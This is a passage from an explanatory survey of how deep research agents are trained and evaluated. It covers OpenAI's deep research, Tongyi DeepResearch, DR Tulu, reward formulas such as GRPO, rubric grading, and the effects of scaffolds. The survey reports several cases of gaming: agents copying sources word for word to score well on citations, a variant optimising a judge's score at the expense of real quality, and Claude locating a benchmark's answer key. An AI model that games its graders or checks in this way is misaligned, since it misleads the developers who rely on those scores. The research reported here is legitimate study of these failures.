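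OpenAI warned in its launch post that deep research could invent facts, confuse rumours with authoritative information, and fail to convey how uncertain it was. The system card includes some evidence of this last problem. OpenAI ran the model on BBQ, a test for social stereotyping in which some questions are deliberately ambiguous and the right answer is "unknown". Deep research was right on 95% of the questions with a clear answer but only 63% of the ambiguous ones. OpenAI attributed this to the model's reluctance to answer that it did not know. An earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, had the same tendency, so the research training may not have caused the problem, but it evidently didn't remove it.

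On another test, PersonQA, which asks for facts about people, OpenAI counted some of the model's correct answers as errors because the answer key was out of date. For example, the model might correctly list more children of a well-known person than the key did. The same problem can occur in training, where a grader using an old stored answer penalises the model for finding newer and better information.

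These results are now out of date. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 84.4% on BrowseComp, 33 points more than the original deep research.

### Which model does the research in late 2026

OpenAI's account of the training describes the model it launched in February 2025, and the product has since changed. Even in 2025, the name "deep research" covered more than one model. When users had used up their monthly allowance of the full version, OpenAI automatically switched them to a lighter version based on o4-mini. In July 2025, the company launched ChatGPT agent, which could do deep research with a visual browser, but kept the original product as a separate option.

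The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports that OpenAI replaced o3 and o4-mini with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. OpenAI's update to its launch post that month lists new controls and a new report view but does not mention the model. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5.2 for research or gave the ordinary one tools and instructions.

That answer was correct for about four months. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), which tracks changes to the product, reports that OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT in June and moved existing conversations to GPT-5.5. Someone who repeated a February question in July could get a different report because the model had changed, even if they used the same prompt and approved the same plan.

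As of late November 2026, OpenAI's help page says that deep research uses "the latest models" by default and that users can choose an older one, but it does not name a model. According to the 7 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Sol is the model for ordinary chats on paid plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* adds that GPT-6 has replaced the menu option formerly called "Latest". A paying user who starts deep research from an ordinary chat is therefore probably using GPT-6 Sol, though neither page connects that model to deep research.

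The guess is weaker for everybody else. For users on the free plan, the October release notes list GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, while the page about models lists the older GPT-5.6 Luna. An earlier version of the changelog, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, also announced on 9 September that deep research was available in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Those products offer a different selection of models. The version published at the end of October lacks this announcement but keeps other entries from that day.

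If the model is GPT-6 Sol, the public knows much less about its training than about the original's. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained the two models "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra", its larger model, which gives no information about browsing tasks, rubrics or citation checks. GPT-5.5's BrowseComp score suggests that OpenAI now teaches web research to its general-purpose models, but this is an inference from performance. It does not establish whether the current product, like the original, was trained on the result of the whole research task.

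Users can now see more of a run than they could in 2025. The finished report comes with a list of the sources used and an activity history, and organisations on enterprise plans can retrieve records of deep research activity through an API. These records help establish what the agent did, but they cannot replace an account of what its training rewarded.

Developers have gone through a similar change. OpenAI used to offer them two models built for deep research, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research. OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes them as "specialized variants" and records that the company shut both down on 23 July 2026. It suggests replacing each with GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model.

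The shutdown also makes the original claims harder to check. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) gave 26 August as the date for o3's removal from ChatGPT, and OpenAI plans to withdraw the standard o3 from developers on 11 December. OpenAI says it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for customers who need a retired model. Without such an arrangement, an outside researcher cannot measure what the extra training added by testing o3-deep-research and the standard o3 with the same tools.

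## Tongyi DeepResearch and DR Tulu: training methods published in full

OpenAI never published enough about its training for an outsider to repeat it, but two other groups have come much closer. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025) describes an agent from Tongyi Lab, part of the Chinese company Alibaba. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller agent, built mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Ai2 released that agent's successor on 1 December 2026, and *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) explains how they trained it.

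All three models run their own loop and learned through reinforcement learning on whole research tasks. The published methods show what end-to-end training can consist of. They are not evidence of how OpenAI trained deep research, because OpenAI may have used different questions, rewards and algorithms.

| | Tongyi DeepResearch | DR Tulu | DR Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
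| Questions for reinforcement learning | Synthetic, with short answers | About 9,000 open-ended questions, many from real users | Synthetic, written from collections of documents |
| Imitation of example trajectories | Yes, from open models | Yes, about 16,000, mostly from GPT-5 | None |
| Search during reinforcement learning | A copy of Wikipedia for experiments, the live web for the final training | Live web | Simulated |
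| Reward | 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | Rubric score, plus rewards for citations, searching and format | Checks written together with each question |

Ai2 published the training methods for its two models more fully than the Tongyi team did for Tongyi DeepResearch. The Tongyi team says it released its "complete solutions", but Shao and colleagues list only the model's weights and evaluation code as public, not its training code or data.

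### Where the questions come from

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of questions that take many searches to answer but have answers a grader can check. People rarely write such questions, and paying experts to write them is slow and expensive, so the Tongyi team generates them automatically. Its software builds a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and things, by following links at random and searching the web for more facts. A model writes a question about one part of the network, and the software then makes the clues vaguer so the question is harder.

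One published example concerns a military officer who governed "a western North American territory" and whose report on a mineral discovery led to a commemorative coin. The task is to name the regiment that replaced his old unit in an exchange in the 1930s. To reach the answer, the 12th Cavalry, an agent has to identify the officer as Richard Mason, military governor of California at the start of the gold rush, and then trace his regiment through 80 years of reorganisation. As with the EMNLP question, the later searches depend on the earlier ones.

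The software has the answer before it writes the question, which makes grading easy, but no person checks the answer. Another of the team's example questions, about two silicon compounds, asks by what percentage a bond lengthens and which interaction between orbitals weakens most. The answer key gives no percentage, and the interaction it lists involves a silicon-carbon bond, which neither compound has. If the team used this question in reinforcement learning, a model that answered it correctly would have received no reward.

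DR Tulu's questions came largely from people using two search services. Shao and colleagues had a model rate how much searching and planning each query would require, and discarded most of them. These questions are more realistic, but they call for long reports, which can't be checked against a single correct answer.

### Imitation before reinforcement

A model that has never used a search tool fails so often that reinforcement learning has few successful attempts to learn from. Tongyi and DR Tulu therefore first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example trajectories. Other models wrote the examples for these two agents, whereas people provided them for WebGPT.

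The Tongyi team added an earlier stage, which it calls mid-training. In this stage, the model continued its basic training in predicting the next piece of text, using a large set of synthetic examples of planning, reasoning and tool use. The team generated some of these examples without running real searches.

In DR Tulu's case, the instructions to GPT-5 required at least four searches and a retrieved source for every significant claim. DR Tulu's initial behavior therefore came partly from a public prompt and partly from GPT-5, whose training OpenAI has not described in comparable detail.

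Researchers disagree about whether imitation is necessary. When Shao and colleagues skipped it, reinforcement learning still improved the model greatly, but less than when the model was first trained on just 5% of the examples. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Tencent, started from the same Qwen3-8B and found that reinforcement learning alone could teach it to search reliably ten or more times in a run. In their experience, imitation tended to lock the model into searching repeatedly, even for simple questions.

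The difference may come from the grading. The Tencent group trained on questions with short answers, while a judge model scored DR Tulu's reports. Shao and colleagues suggest that when every report is poor, the judge may choose between them on superficial features. This problem doesn't arise when short answers are checked against an answer key.

### How a run earns credit

All this prepares the model for the reinforcement learning itself. Both teams used versions of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The model attempts the same question several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others in its group. If r is the reward for one run, its advantage is

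A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, the number used for DR Tulu, and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct run gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong run gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. The sign determines whether training makes a run's text more or less likely, and the size determines how strongly.

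A correct run gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other runs are correct. If only one run in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every run's score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. The Tongyi team therefore removed questions that its model always or never answered correctly, and added harder ones as the model improved.

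Its formula also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. Questions with very lopsided results would count for relatively less.

Basic GRPO gives the same advantage to every token, or piece of a word, that the model wrote in a run. If a correct run contained five searches and only two found anything useful, all five would still receive +1.73, as would the reasoning between them. A useful search in a failed run would receive −0.58. DR Tulu's training excluded text returned by tools from this calculation because the model did not write it. The model therefore learns what to search for without learning to imitate the pages it finds.

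Over thousands of questions, many of these errors cancel out. A pointless search that is equally common in correct and wrong runs gets no net credit on average. But suppose that in this group of eight, the model checked Wikipedia first in both correct runs and in three of the six wrong ones. The total credit for the habit is 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.7, whether or not Wikipedia contributed to the answers. Training can therefore strengthen a habit that nobody chose and no instruction mentions, just because it is more common in correct runs.

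The limits on a run also affect what the model learns. The Tongyi team trained three versions that could hold 32,000, 48,000 or 64,000 tokens at once, using questions selected to suit the largest. As training went on, responses grew longer in the 64,000-token version, stayed about the same length in the 48,000-token version, and grew shorter in the 32,000-token version. The team says the smallest version became more efficient, but it also earned the lowest reward, because many of the questions needed more tokens than it could hold.

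### Tongyi's heavier mode

The finished Tongyi model has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. It works in a plain ReAct loop with five tools: web search, a page reader, Python, Google Scholar and a file reader. In the team's tests, it could make up to 128 tool calls per question. The team justifies this simple design with Sutton's bitter lesson, as Martin did for LangChain's rewrite, and warns that rigid scaffolds may become obsolete as models improve.

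Tongyi DeepResearch nevertheless got its best results with an added procedure called Heavy Mode, in which code starts several agents on the same question. Each agent searches in its own way and finishes with an answer and a summary of its findings. A further model call then uses all the answers and summaries to write the final answer.

| Percentage correct | OpenAI's deep research | Tongyi, single agent | Tongyi, Heavy Mode |
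|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 26.6 | 32.9 | 38.3 |
| BrowseComp | 51.5 | 43.4 | 58.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (in Chinese) | 42.9 | 46.7 | 58.1 |

The first row is not quite a fair comparison, because the Tongyi team used only the exam's 2,154 questions without images. The team also ran the single agent three times on each BrowseComp question. On average it was right 43.4% of the time, but at least one of the three attempts was right for 59.6% of the questions. Heavy Mode, which runs several agents and combines their results, helps a great deal because a single attempt often misses an answer that another attempt finds.

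Heavy Mode makes the outline of a run predictable again, because code determines how many agents start and when their results are combined. It also creates a new problem for auditors, because the model that writes the final answer sees only summaries and can't check them against the original pages if an agent misread one. Even a single agent sees only the question, its own running report, and its latest action and result at each step. To trace an error, an auditor would need the complete log of every agent.

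Shao and colleagues found an even larger gain with WebThinker, another open research model. Running it inside a fixed report-writing procedure raised its average score on four long-answer benchmarks from 28.9 to 50.2. But fixed procedures could not adapt to short questions. When asked to name two scientists in fewer than ten words, Ai2's scripted ScholarQA system replied with two full sentences and citations.

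### Rubrics that change during training

DR Tulu had to learn to write reports, so its main reward came from rubrics. A judge model scores how well the report meets each criterion, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, if a rubric has two positive criteria, each with a weight of 1, and the report meets one fully and the other partly, the reward is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If the report also fully displays a fault with a weight of −1, the reward falls to 0.5 / 2 = 0.25.

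The model learns whatever raises this score. A superficial mention or an invented fact can satisfy a vague criterion such as "discuss benchmarks", but a criterion that names the benchmarks is harder to satisfy without doing the research. When a model wrote criteria from memory, only 22% were this specific. Shao and colleagues raised the share to 56% by running a search on each question first and giving the results to the model that wrote the rubric.

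Even a good rubric can't cover everything a model will try, so theirs evolved during training. After the agent had produced eight reports on a question, GPT-4.1 compared them, along with their search results, and wrote new criteria. Some rewarded strengths that the existing rubric had missed, and others penalised bad behaviour, including attempts to exploit the grader, such as copying passages from sources word for word, which could earn a report nearly perfect marks for its citations. The software then discarded any new criterion on which all eight reports scored the same, since it could not help rank them, and kept the five on which the reports' scores varied most.

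Shao and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. They turned off the search tools and started with one weak criterion, that the survey should mention the first paper on the subject. Some of the model's responses were mostly Python code. The evolving rubric soon penalised irrelevant code, which then became less common. That fault was easy to spot, but no negative criterion would appear for an exploit that GPT-4.1 judged to be good work.

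The evolving criteria had a modest benefit in the main experiments. Removing them while keeping the initial search-based criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to two points. Using a single general rubric for all questions did worse. After 500 training steps, it had raised the score on a test of scientific literature reviews from 73.4 to 80.6 but lowered the scores on the other three benchmarks.

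Evolving rubrics did not solve the problem of exploitation either. The version of DR Tulu that skipped imitation earned the highest reward in training, but it scored much lower on outside benchmarks and made far more tool calls. Choosing a model by training reward alone would therefore have selected the wrong one. Shao and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that models learned to produce answers that the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored highly but other graders did not.

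### A reward switched off and on

It is unclear whether or how OpenAI's grader checked citations. DR Tulu's judge compared each claim with the passages cited for it. This comparison determined 60% of the citation reward, and the other 40% depended on whether the citations pointed to passages the agent had retrieved. A report could therefore earn 40% of the citation reward by citing retrieved passages that supported none of its claims.

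The checks required many extra model calls, which slowed training badly. Since the citation score had levelled off, Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps. In a direct comparison over the next 650 steps, the average benchmark score was no worse without the reward (61.2) than with it (60.6). But citation quality later declined, too slowly for the short comparison to catch, and they turned the reward back on at step 3,350.

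On the literature-review benchmark, the finished model's citation precision, which measures how relevant the cited passages are to the claims, was 90.5%, compared with 65.3% before reinforcement learning and 77.4% for OpenAI's deep research. The model averaged 65.6 on the four long-answer benchmarks, compared with 53.9 after imitation alone and 31.9 for the original Qwen3-8B with the same search tools. Imitation therefore raised the average score almost twice as much as reinforcement learning did.

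OpenAI's deep research averaged 64.9, although some of its scores came from samples of 100 questions. In a separate test of 47 expert questions about gene variants, GPT-5 and Gemini with search tools found more of the key facts than DR Tulu did. DR Tulu's advantage is price, at about $0.002 per literature question compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's product.

### DR Tulu 2 and the simulated web

Training on the live web is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. DR Tulu's main run lasted 70 days on 16 GPUs (the chips that run AI models), and more GPUs would not have helped because the search services limited the number of requests. The researchers also accidentally ran out of search credits, so the model trained for a while with a search tool that returned only errors, though it still improved overall.

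Search results for the same query also change over time. When the researchers sent 100 queries to Google twice within a short time, the two lists of ten results for each query shared fewer than eight on average. After a week, they shared about six. Two runs that begin with the same query can therefore diverge, even if the model behaves identically.

Chen and colleagues avoid this with DR-Anything, a system that builds a local substitute for the web. It starts from a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. A research agent explores the collection from each seed and uses what it finds to write a question and a way of checking the answer. The system then predicts which searches an agent would try for the question, runs them once on the real web, and stores the pages. During training, the agent searches only these stored pages.

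The researchers built three such environments, for general web search, company financial filings and scientific literature. Local search cut the time a run spent waiting for results from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. In the same comparison, search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52.

Earlier agents trained on local collections often did worse than those trained on the live web, so Chen and colleagues tested their models on the live web after training. The untrained model scored 27.5%, the model trained with live search 35.4%, and the model trained in simulation 38.2%. The 2.8-point difference between the two trained models is weak evidence that simulation is better, but simulation did no apparent harm. With the same training questions, the expanded collection gave better results than a fixed one such as Wikipedia.

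The finished model, DR-Tulu2-4B, has four billion parameters and was trained only by reinforcement learning, without example trajectories from a stronger model. It averaged 49.3 on ten research benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent, and came first among open research agents on nine of them. Qwen3.5-397B, a general-purpose model almost 100 times as large, averaged only 0.9 points more. On BrowseComp, DR-Tulu2-4B scored 44.6%, slightly more than Tongyi's single agent. Adding training in the science and finance environments also improved its results on tasks outside those fields.

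Starting without imitation worked here, though it had worked poorly for the first DR Tulu. The researchers also changed the starting model, the questions and the search environment, so comparing the two projects does not show whether imitation helps.

Surprisingly, agents trained with a weaker search engine searched more persistently, and later answered more questions correctly on the live web, than agents trained with a stronger one that matched documents by meaning. The likely reason is that GRPO reinforces successful runs. When a good search engine finds the right page at once, a run can succeed after one query, so training reinforces stopping early. With a poor search engine, the runs that succeed are mostly those that rephrase the query and try again.

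Training in the environment was enough to make the agent persistent, without instructions in a prompt or rubric. A developer who read only the instructions and the reward would not have predicted the difference. Persistence helps when a fact is hard to find, but it can also lead an agent to use methods nobody intended, as when Claude found a benchmark's answer key.

### What outsiders can test

In *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, Wiggers (2026) announced the release of the model's weights, data and code, and Chen and colleagues also released the training environments. Researchers can therefore repeat the search-engine experiment, or try a search engine that often returns unreliable pages and see which habits result. Because the stored collection does not change, two agents that send the same query can get the same results, so any difference between the agents must come from something other than the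 search results.

Ai2 published the first DR Tulu at two stages of training. *DR Tulu SFT 8B* is the model after imitation learning and before reinforcement learning, and *DR Tulu 8B* is the finished model. Anyone can give both models the same questions and tools and measure how reinforcement learning changed the way they search and cite. Repeating the whole training run is less practical, since it took about 27,000 GPU hours.

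Outsiders cannot retrain Tongyi on the original data, but they have its weights and can test it under conditions that its developers did not choose. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of vaguely worded requests, gave Tongyi, DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 the same limit of 15 tool calls. DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 also used the same scaffold and tools, so differences between those two come from the models.

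*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) tested Tongyi and another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with two search engines. On 830 questions in 12 languages, Qwen answered 5.2% correctly with a keyword search engine and 18.0% with one that matches by meaning, although its weights were the same in both tests. A published score for an open agent therefore describes the model together with its search engine, and an outsider needs both to check it.

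## Hugging Face's copy and later experiments: how much training adds

A better search engine, browser or scaffold can raise an agent's score without any change to the model, so if a trained agent beats an untrained one, training is only one possible cause. This problem was already visible two days after OpenAI launched deep research, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published a copy its team had built in 24 hours.

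Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes a model-run loop with a text-only web browser and a file reader, both borrowed with few changes from Microsoft's Magentic-One agent. The program, Open Deep Research, is unrelated to LangChain's program of the same name. Hugging Face's version ran on o1, which OpenAI had not trained for web research.

The team tested its copy on GAIA's 165 public questions. To answer one of them, the agent has to recognise the fruits in a 2008 painting, identify the ocean liner that was used as a prop in the film *The Last Voyage*, find the ship's breakfast menu from October 1949, and list the fruits that appear in both, in clockwise order. The copy answered 55.15% of the questions correctly, compared with about 46% for Magentic-One and 67.36% for OpenAI's deep research.

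### Tool calls written as code

Many agents write tool calls in JSON, a text format for structured data. Each call names a tool and its inputs, and the model usually waits for the result before writing the next one. Hugging Face's agent instead writes a short Python program in which the tools are functions. The program can repeat a search in a loop, store the result and pass it to another tool. In Hugging Face's example, four parallel chains of five actions would take 20 JSON calls but only one program. Earlier research the team cites found that agents needed about 30% fewer steps when they wrote code.

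When the team switched the same system to JSON, without retraining anything, its score fell 22 points to 33%. That drop is nearly twice the gap between the copy and OpenAI's product. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the result comes from a one-day project and the post does not say how many runs the team made or how carefully it adapted the prompts to JSON. Hugging Face also has an interest in the result, because it promotes a software library built around code actions.

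Code actions also affect what a developer can predict and log. A limit of 20 steps restricts a JSON agent to roughly 20 tool calls, but a single step of a code-writing agent can contain dozens of searches. An auditor needs both the text of each program and a record of the calls it made when it ran.

### What the 12-point gap contains

OpenAI's agent started from a stronger model, an early version of o3. It also had a different browser, and its developers had much longer than a day to tune it. Any of these differences, or the training, could account for some of the 12 points.

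Commentators offered different explanations. Hugging Face thought OpenAI's browser probably helped, and made building a better browser its own next project. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* pointed to OpenAI's training of o3 for web tasks. It contrasted this with the copy's use of open-source models, but Hugging Face had announced that its 55% result was "powered by o1", which is proprietary. Neither reported a test that could separate the effect of the browser from that of the training.

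The gap is also smaller than it looks, since twelve points on 165 questions is about 20 answers. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on another agent, lists the copy's score on GAIA's hardest level as 34.6%, against OpenAI's 47.6%. That level has 26 questions, so the difference there is three or four answers.

Later results did not establish how much training adds, because most teams tested their own scaffold with whatever model they preferred. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GAIA results for one model, DeepSeek V3, in at least six scaffolds. Measuring what training adds requires keeping the base model, tools and scaffold the same and changing only the weights.

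### DeepResearcher: one base model, before and after

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *DeepResearcher*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on the live web, using 80,000 questions with short answers. The agent could make up to ten tool calls per question. They compared it with Search-o1, which relies on prompting, and with agents that other groups had trained to retrieve text from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

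| Percentage judged correct | Search-o1 with web search | Best retrieval-trained agent | DeepResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.1 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 69.5 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| HotpotQA | 42.4 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.7 | 65.8 | 66.6 |
| MuSiQue | 19.7 | 28.3 | 29.3 |
| Bamboogle | 53.6 | 65.6 | 72.8 |
| PopQA | 43.4 | 47.0 | 52.7 |

The paper's headline gains, "up to 28.9 points" over prompting and 7.2 over the retrieval-trained agents, are the largest differences in the table. The average gain over Search-o1 is about 16 points, and about 13 on the last three tests, which supplied no training questions. DeepResearcher gained less than two points over the best retrieval-trained agent on four of the seven tests. On Natural Questions, where one page often contains the answer, even a prompted model simply given Wikipedia passages scored 59.6%.

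The description of the prompted agents doesn't specify a model, so the base model may also have differed. The training curve avoids this problem because the agent kept the same base model and tools throughout. The agent's F1 score, which measures word overlap between its answers and the answer key, rose from 0.375 to about 0.55 as a result of training.

Some of that rise may come from phrasing, because a model that learns to give short answers in the expected form can improve its F1 score without finding anything new. On Natural Questions, for example, Search-o1 had an F1 score of only 32.4 out of 100, although the judge accepted 55.1% of its answers.

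Zheng and colleagues also report that training produced planning, cross-checking and a willingness to admit failure. Their evidence is a handful of individual trajectories, and they don't count how often the untrained model did the same things. The reward is an especially doubtful explanation for the admissions of failure, because it gave them about as little credit as wrong answers.

### How much the training recipe matters

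In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with the same Qwen model. They trained their first agent as DeepResearcher was trained, using GRPO with F1 as the reward. They then changed the recipe in stages and tested the resulting agents on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, with four attempts per question. The average score rose from 61.4% to 71.1%, and from 26.2% to 49.2% on 103 text-only GAIA questions.

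One change was to compute the reward with a judge model instead of F1. In the Tongyi team's question about Richard Mason's regiment, the correct answer is "12th Cavalry". The wrong answer "14th Cavalry" matches one of the two words, so its F1 is 0.5. The correct answer "It was the 12th Cavalry Regiment" contains both words among its six, so its F1 is also 0.5. Training on F1 would therefore reward these two answers equally, while an inexpensive judge model can easily tell them apart.

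The researchers also switched from GRPO to RLOO, a related algorithm that learns only from attempts by the current version of the model. They added harder questions, removed faulty ones, and kept those that the model sometimes answered correctly. The final change involved no training. The scaffold now repaired malformed tool calls or returned an error message instead of ending the run. This raised the average from 69.9% to 71.1%, so training changes account for about 8.5 of the 9.7 points gained.

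The study compares ways of training, so it has no untrained agent to show what training adds in total. Chen and colleagues' test of DR Tulu 2, in which training added 10.7 points, is more useful for that. Whether an agent was trained end-to-end is evidently a poor guide to how good it will be. When Wan and colleagues retested DeepResearcher, it scored 20.6% on the GAIA questions on which their best agent scored 49.2%, though both agents began with the same weights and learned from the results of whole tasks. The agents' tools differed, and Wan and colleagues trained theirs for 320 steps, compared with 34 for DeepResearcher.

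Accuracy gains are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. When Wan and colleagues added harder training questions, accuracy improved only slightly, but responses grew from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The agent also began putting more queries into fewer search calls, although the reward had no term for response length or for how queries were grouped.

### WorkflowOps: a large gain from code

Other researchers have kept the model fixed and changed how software organises its work. *WorkflowOps* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 throughout. The system splits a task into three to seven parts and assigns each to a specialised agent, which is GPT-5 with its own instructions. If no agent in the pool of 35 fits, the system creates one. It arranges the parts using statistics on which agents followed which in earlier successful workflows.

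On 300 problems, WorkflowOps achieved a pass rate of 0.890, compared with 0.751 for MetaAgent, a rival system that also ran on GPT-5.

| Pass rate | MetaAgent | WorkflowOps |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.500 | 0.960 |
| Mathematics | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Question answering | 0.812 | 0.770 |
| Overall | 0.751 | 0.890 |

All of the net gain came from code. Each category is a third of the test, so the code problems raised the overall result by about 15 points and question answering lowered it by more than one point.

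The rivals' code scores in the WorkflowOps test are suspiciously low. AFlow, another system in the comparison, passed 47% of the code problems with GPT-5. In *FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AFlow averaged about 87% on samples from the same two code benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. GPT-4o-mini alone averaged about 74%. The rival systems probably failed problems that GPT-5 could have solved, either because their workflows were unsuitable or because of how the test extracted their code. A score for GPT-5 alone would help to distinguish a gain over the model from a gain over weak rivals, but Cheng and colleagues don't give one.

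Tests of WorkflowOps with parts removed are better evidence that orchestration matters. All of them used GPT-5. The pass rate fell from 0.890 to 0.840 without the statistics from earlier workflows, and to 0.760 when the system matched tasks to agents by keywords instead of meaning.

These results don't carry over easily to deep research, because the test consisted of programming exercises, mathematics problems and short questions rather than long web searches. WorkflowOps did worse than MetaAgent on question answering, the category closest to research. Programming exercises are also easier to divide into parts than a search in which each query depends on the last result.

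A model can learn to orchestrate. In FlowSteer, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to design workflows for a second model, whose weights stayed fixed. With GPT-4o-mini executing the workflows, the trained designer reached 81.3% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 71.8% for an untrained one. A designer trained with one model also helped others, raising Claude Opus 4.5's average, for example, from 78.4% to 87.2%. These tasks were again mathematics, code and question answering, but the result shows that training and scaffolding can be combined.

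### Crossing scaffolds with models on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, a comparison the early GAIA results lacked. The preregistered study used 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh session. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that could request revisions.

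Claude Opus 4.7's score on the second level ranged from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. Counting those attempts as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points.

Even the larger figure does not measure the scaffold's effect alone. The ReAct agent operated a browser page by page, while the other two used a search tool, usually the model provider's own. Opus did about equally well with both of those, so the tools may explain much of the 28 points. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money. A scaffold that requires a written plan may partly make up for the missing reasoning, so its advantage might shrink with reasoning turned on.

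No scaffold was best for every model. The two with identical tools allow a fairer comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, answered only 22.6% of the first-level questions with the scaffold that plans first and then acts, clearly fewer than with the one that uses a planner, actor and rater. Gemini 3.1 Pro got its best second-level result, 86.0%, with the plan-first scaffold, compared with 75.2% with the other.

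The scaffold can change which model appears better. On the second level, GPT-5.5 led Gemini by about 76% to 69% with ReAct, but Gemini led by 86% to 82% with the plan-first scaffold. With only 86 questions, either lead could be due to chance, but a buyer's choice would depend on which result they saw.

On the second level, the plan-first scaffold also had shorter runs than ReAct, averaging 6.4 tool calls per attempt compared with 22. Developers may therefore get shorter and cheaper runs by writing the planning step into the scaffold, even though the model still chooses its tool calls when carrying out the plan.

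### Scaffold and training on the same model

Starace did not test any model before and after research training. Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce measured both kinds of change in *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025). They gave a single agent three basic tools, for searching, reading pages and running Python. The page reader removed links, so the agent could find new pages only by searching. The researchers kept the tools simple so that training questions would stay difficult.

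They first changed the scaffold. Normally, the model reads the whole trajectory as one growing conversation. Two of the base models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-8B, reasoned worse as this conversation grew, and would give up early or repeat themselves. The researchers suspected this was because the models had earlier been trained mostly on problems solved in one step. The new scaffold therefore presents each step as a new question, with the previous tool calls and results attached but the old reasoning removed. It also repairs faulty tool calls and lets the model condense its notes when space runs out.

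They then trained the models by reinforcement learning inside the new scaffold. FRAMES consists of questions that combine facts from several sources.

| Percentage correct | Usual scaffold, untrained | New scaffold, untrained | New scaffold, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B on FRAMES | 58.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B on FRAMES | 52.5 | 58.8 | 63.3 |
| QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam | 12.3 | 13.9 | 16.2 |
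| Qwen3-8B on Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8 | 9.9 | 13.2 |

On FRAMES, the scaffold added 10.0 and 6.3 points, and training added 4.0 and 4.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, training added more than the scaffold. That gain may have little to do with research skill, because these two models answered many of the exam's questions by reasoning without searching, and their training included mathematics and code as well as research.

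The team's best agent, based on gpt-oss-20b, scored 28.7% on the exam, compared with 17.3% for the original model. The two differ in both scaffold and training, so the gain cannot be split between them in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues also blocked websites that might contain benchmark answers. When they retested WebSailor-32B, another research agent, under these conditions, it scored 44.0% on GAIA's text-only questions, below its published 53.2%. Differences of a few points between published scores are therefore weak evidence about training.

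The training succeeded only after a change to the way runs earned credit. The team's formula for a run's advantage is the one in GRPO, except that it also divides by T, the number of steps:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation × T)

In the earlier example with two correct runs out of eight, each step of a correct run received +1.73 and each step of a wrong one −0.58. If a correct run had five steps and a wrong one had 50, the correct run's steps would add up to +8.7 and the wrong run's to −29. Dividing by T makes each run's total +1.73 or −0.58, whatever its length.

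Without this division, the 8-billion-parameter agent made more and more tool calls while its scores fell, and it eventually kept repeating the same call. The researchers attribute this to long runs dominating the calculation, though it is not obvious why penalising long failures should make them more common. Wan and colleagues found that removing a similar length adjustment from GRPO made no clear difference, but their agents stopped after ten turns, so run lengths could vary much less. A developer could not safely assume that either result would hold in the other set-up.

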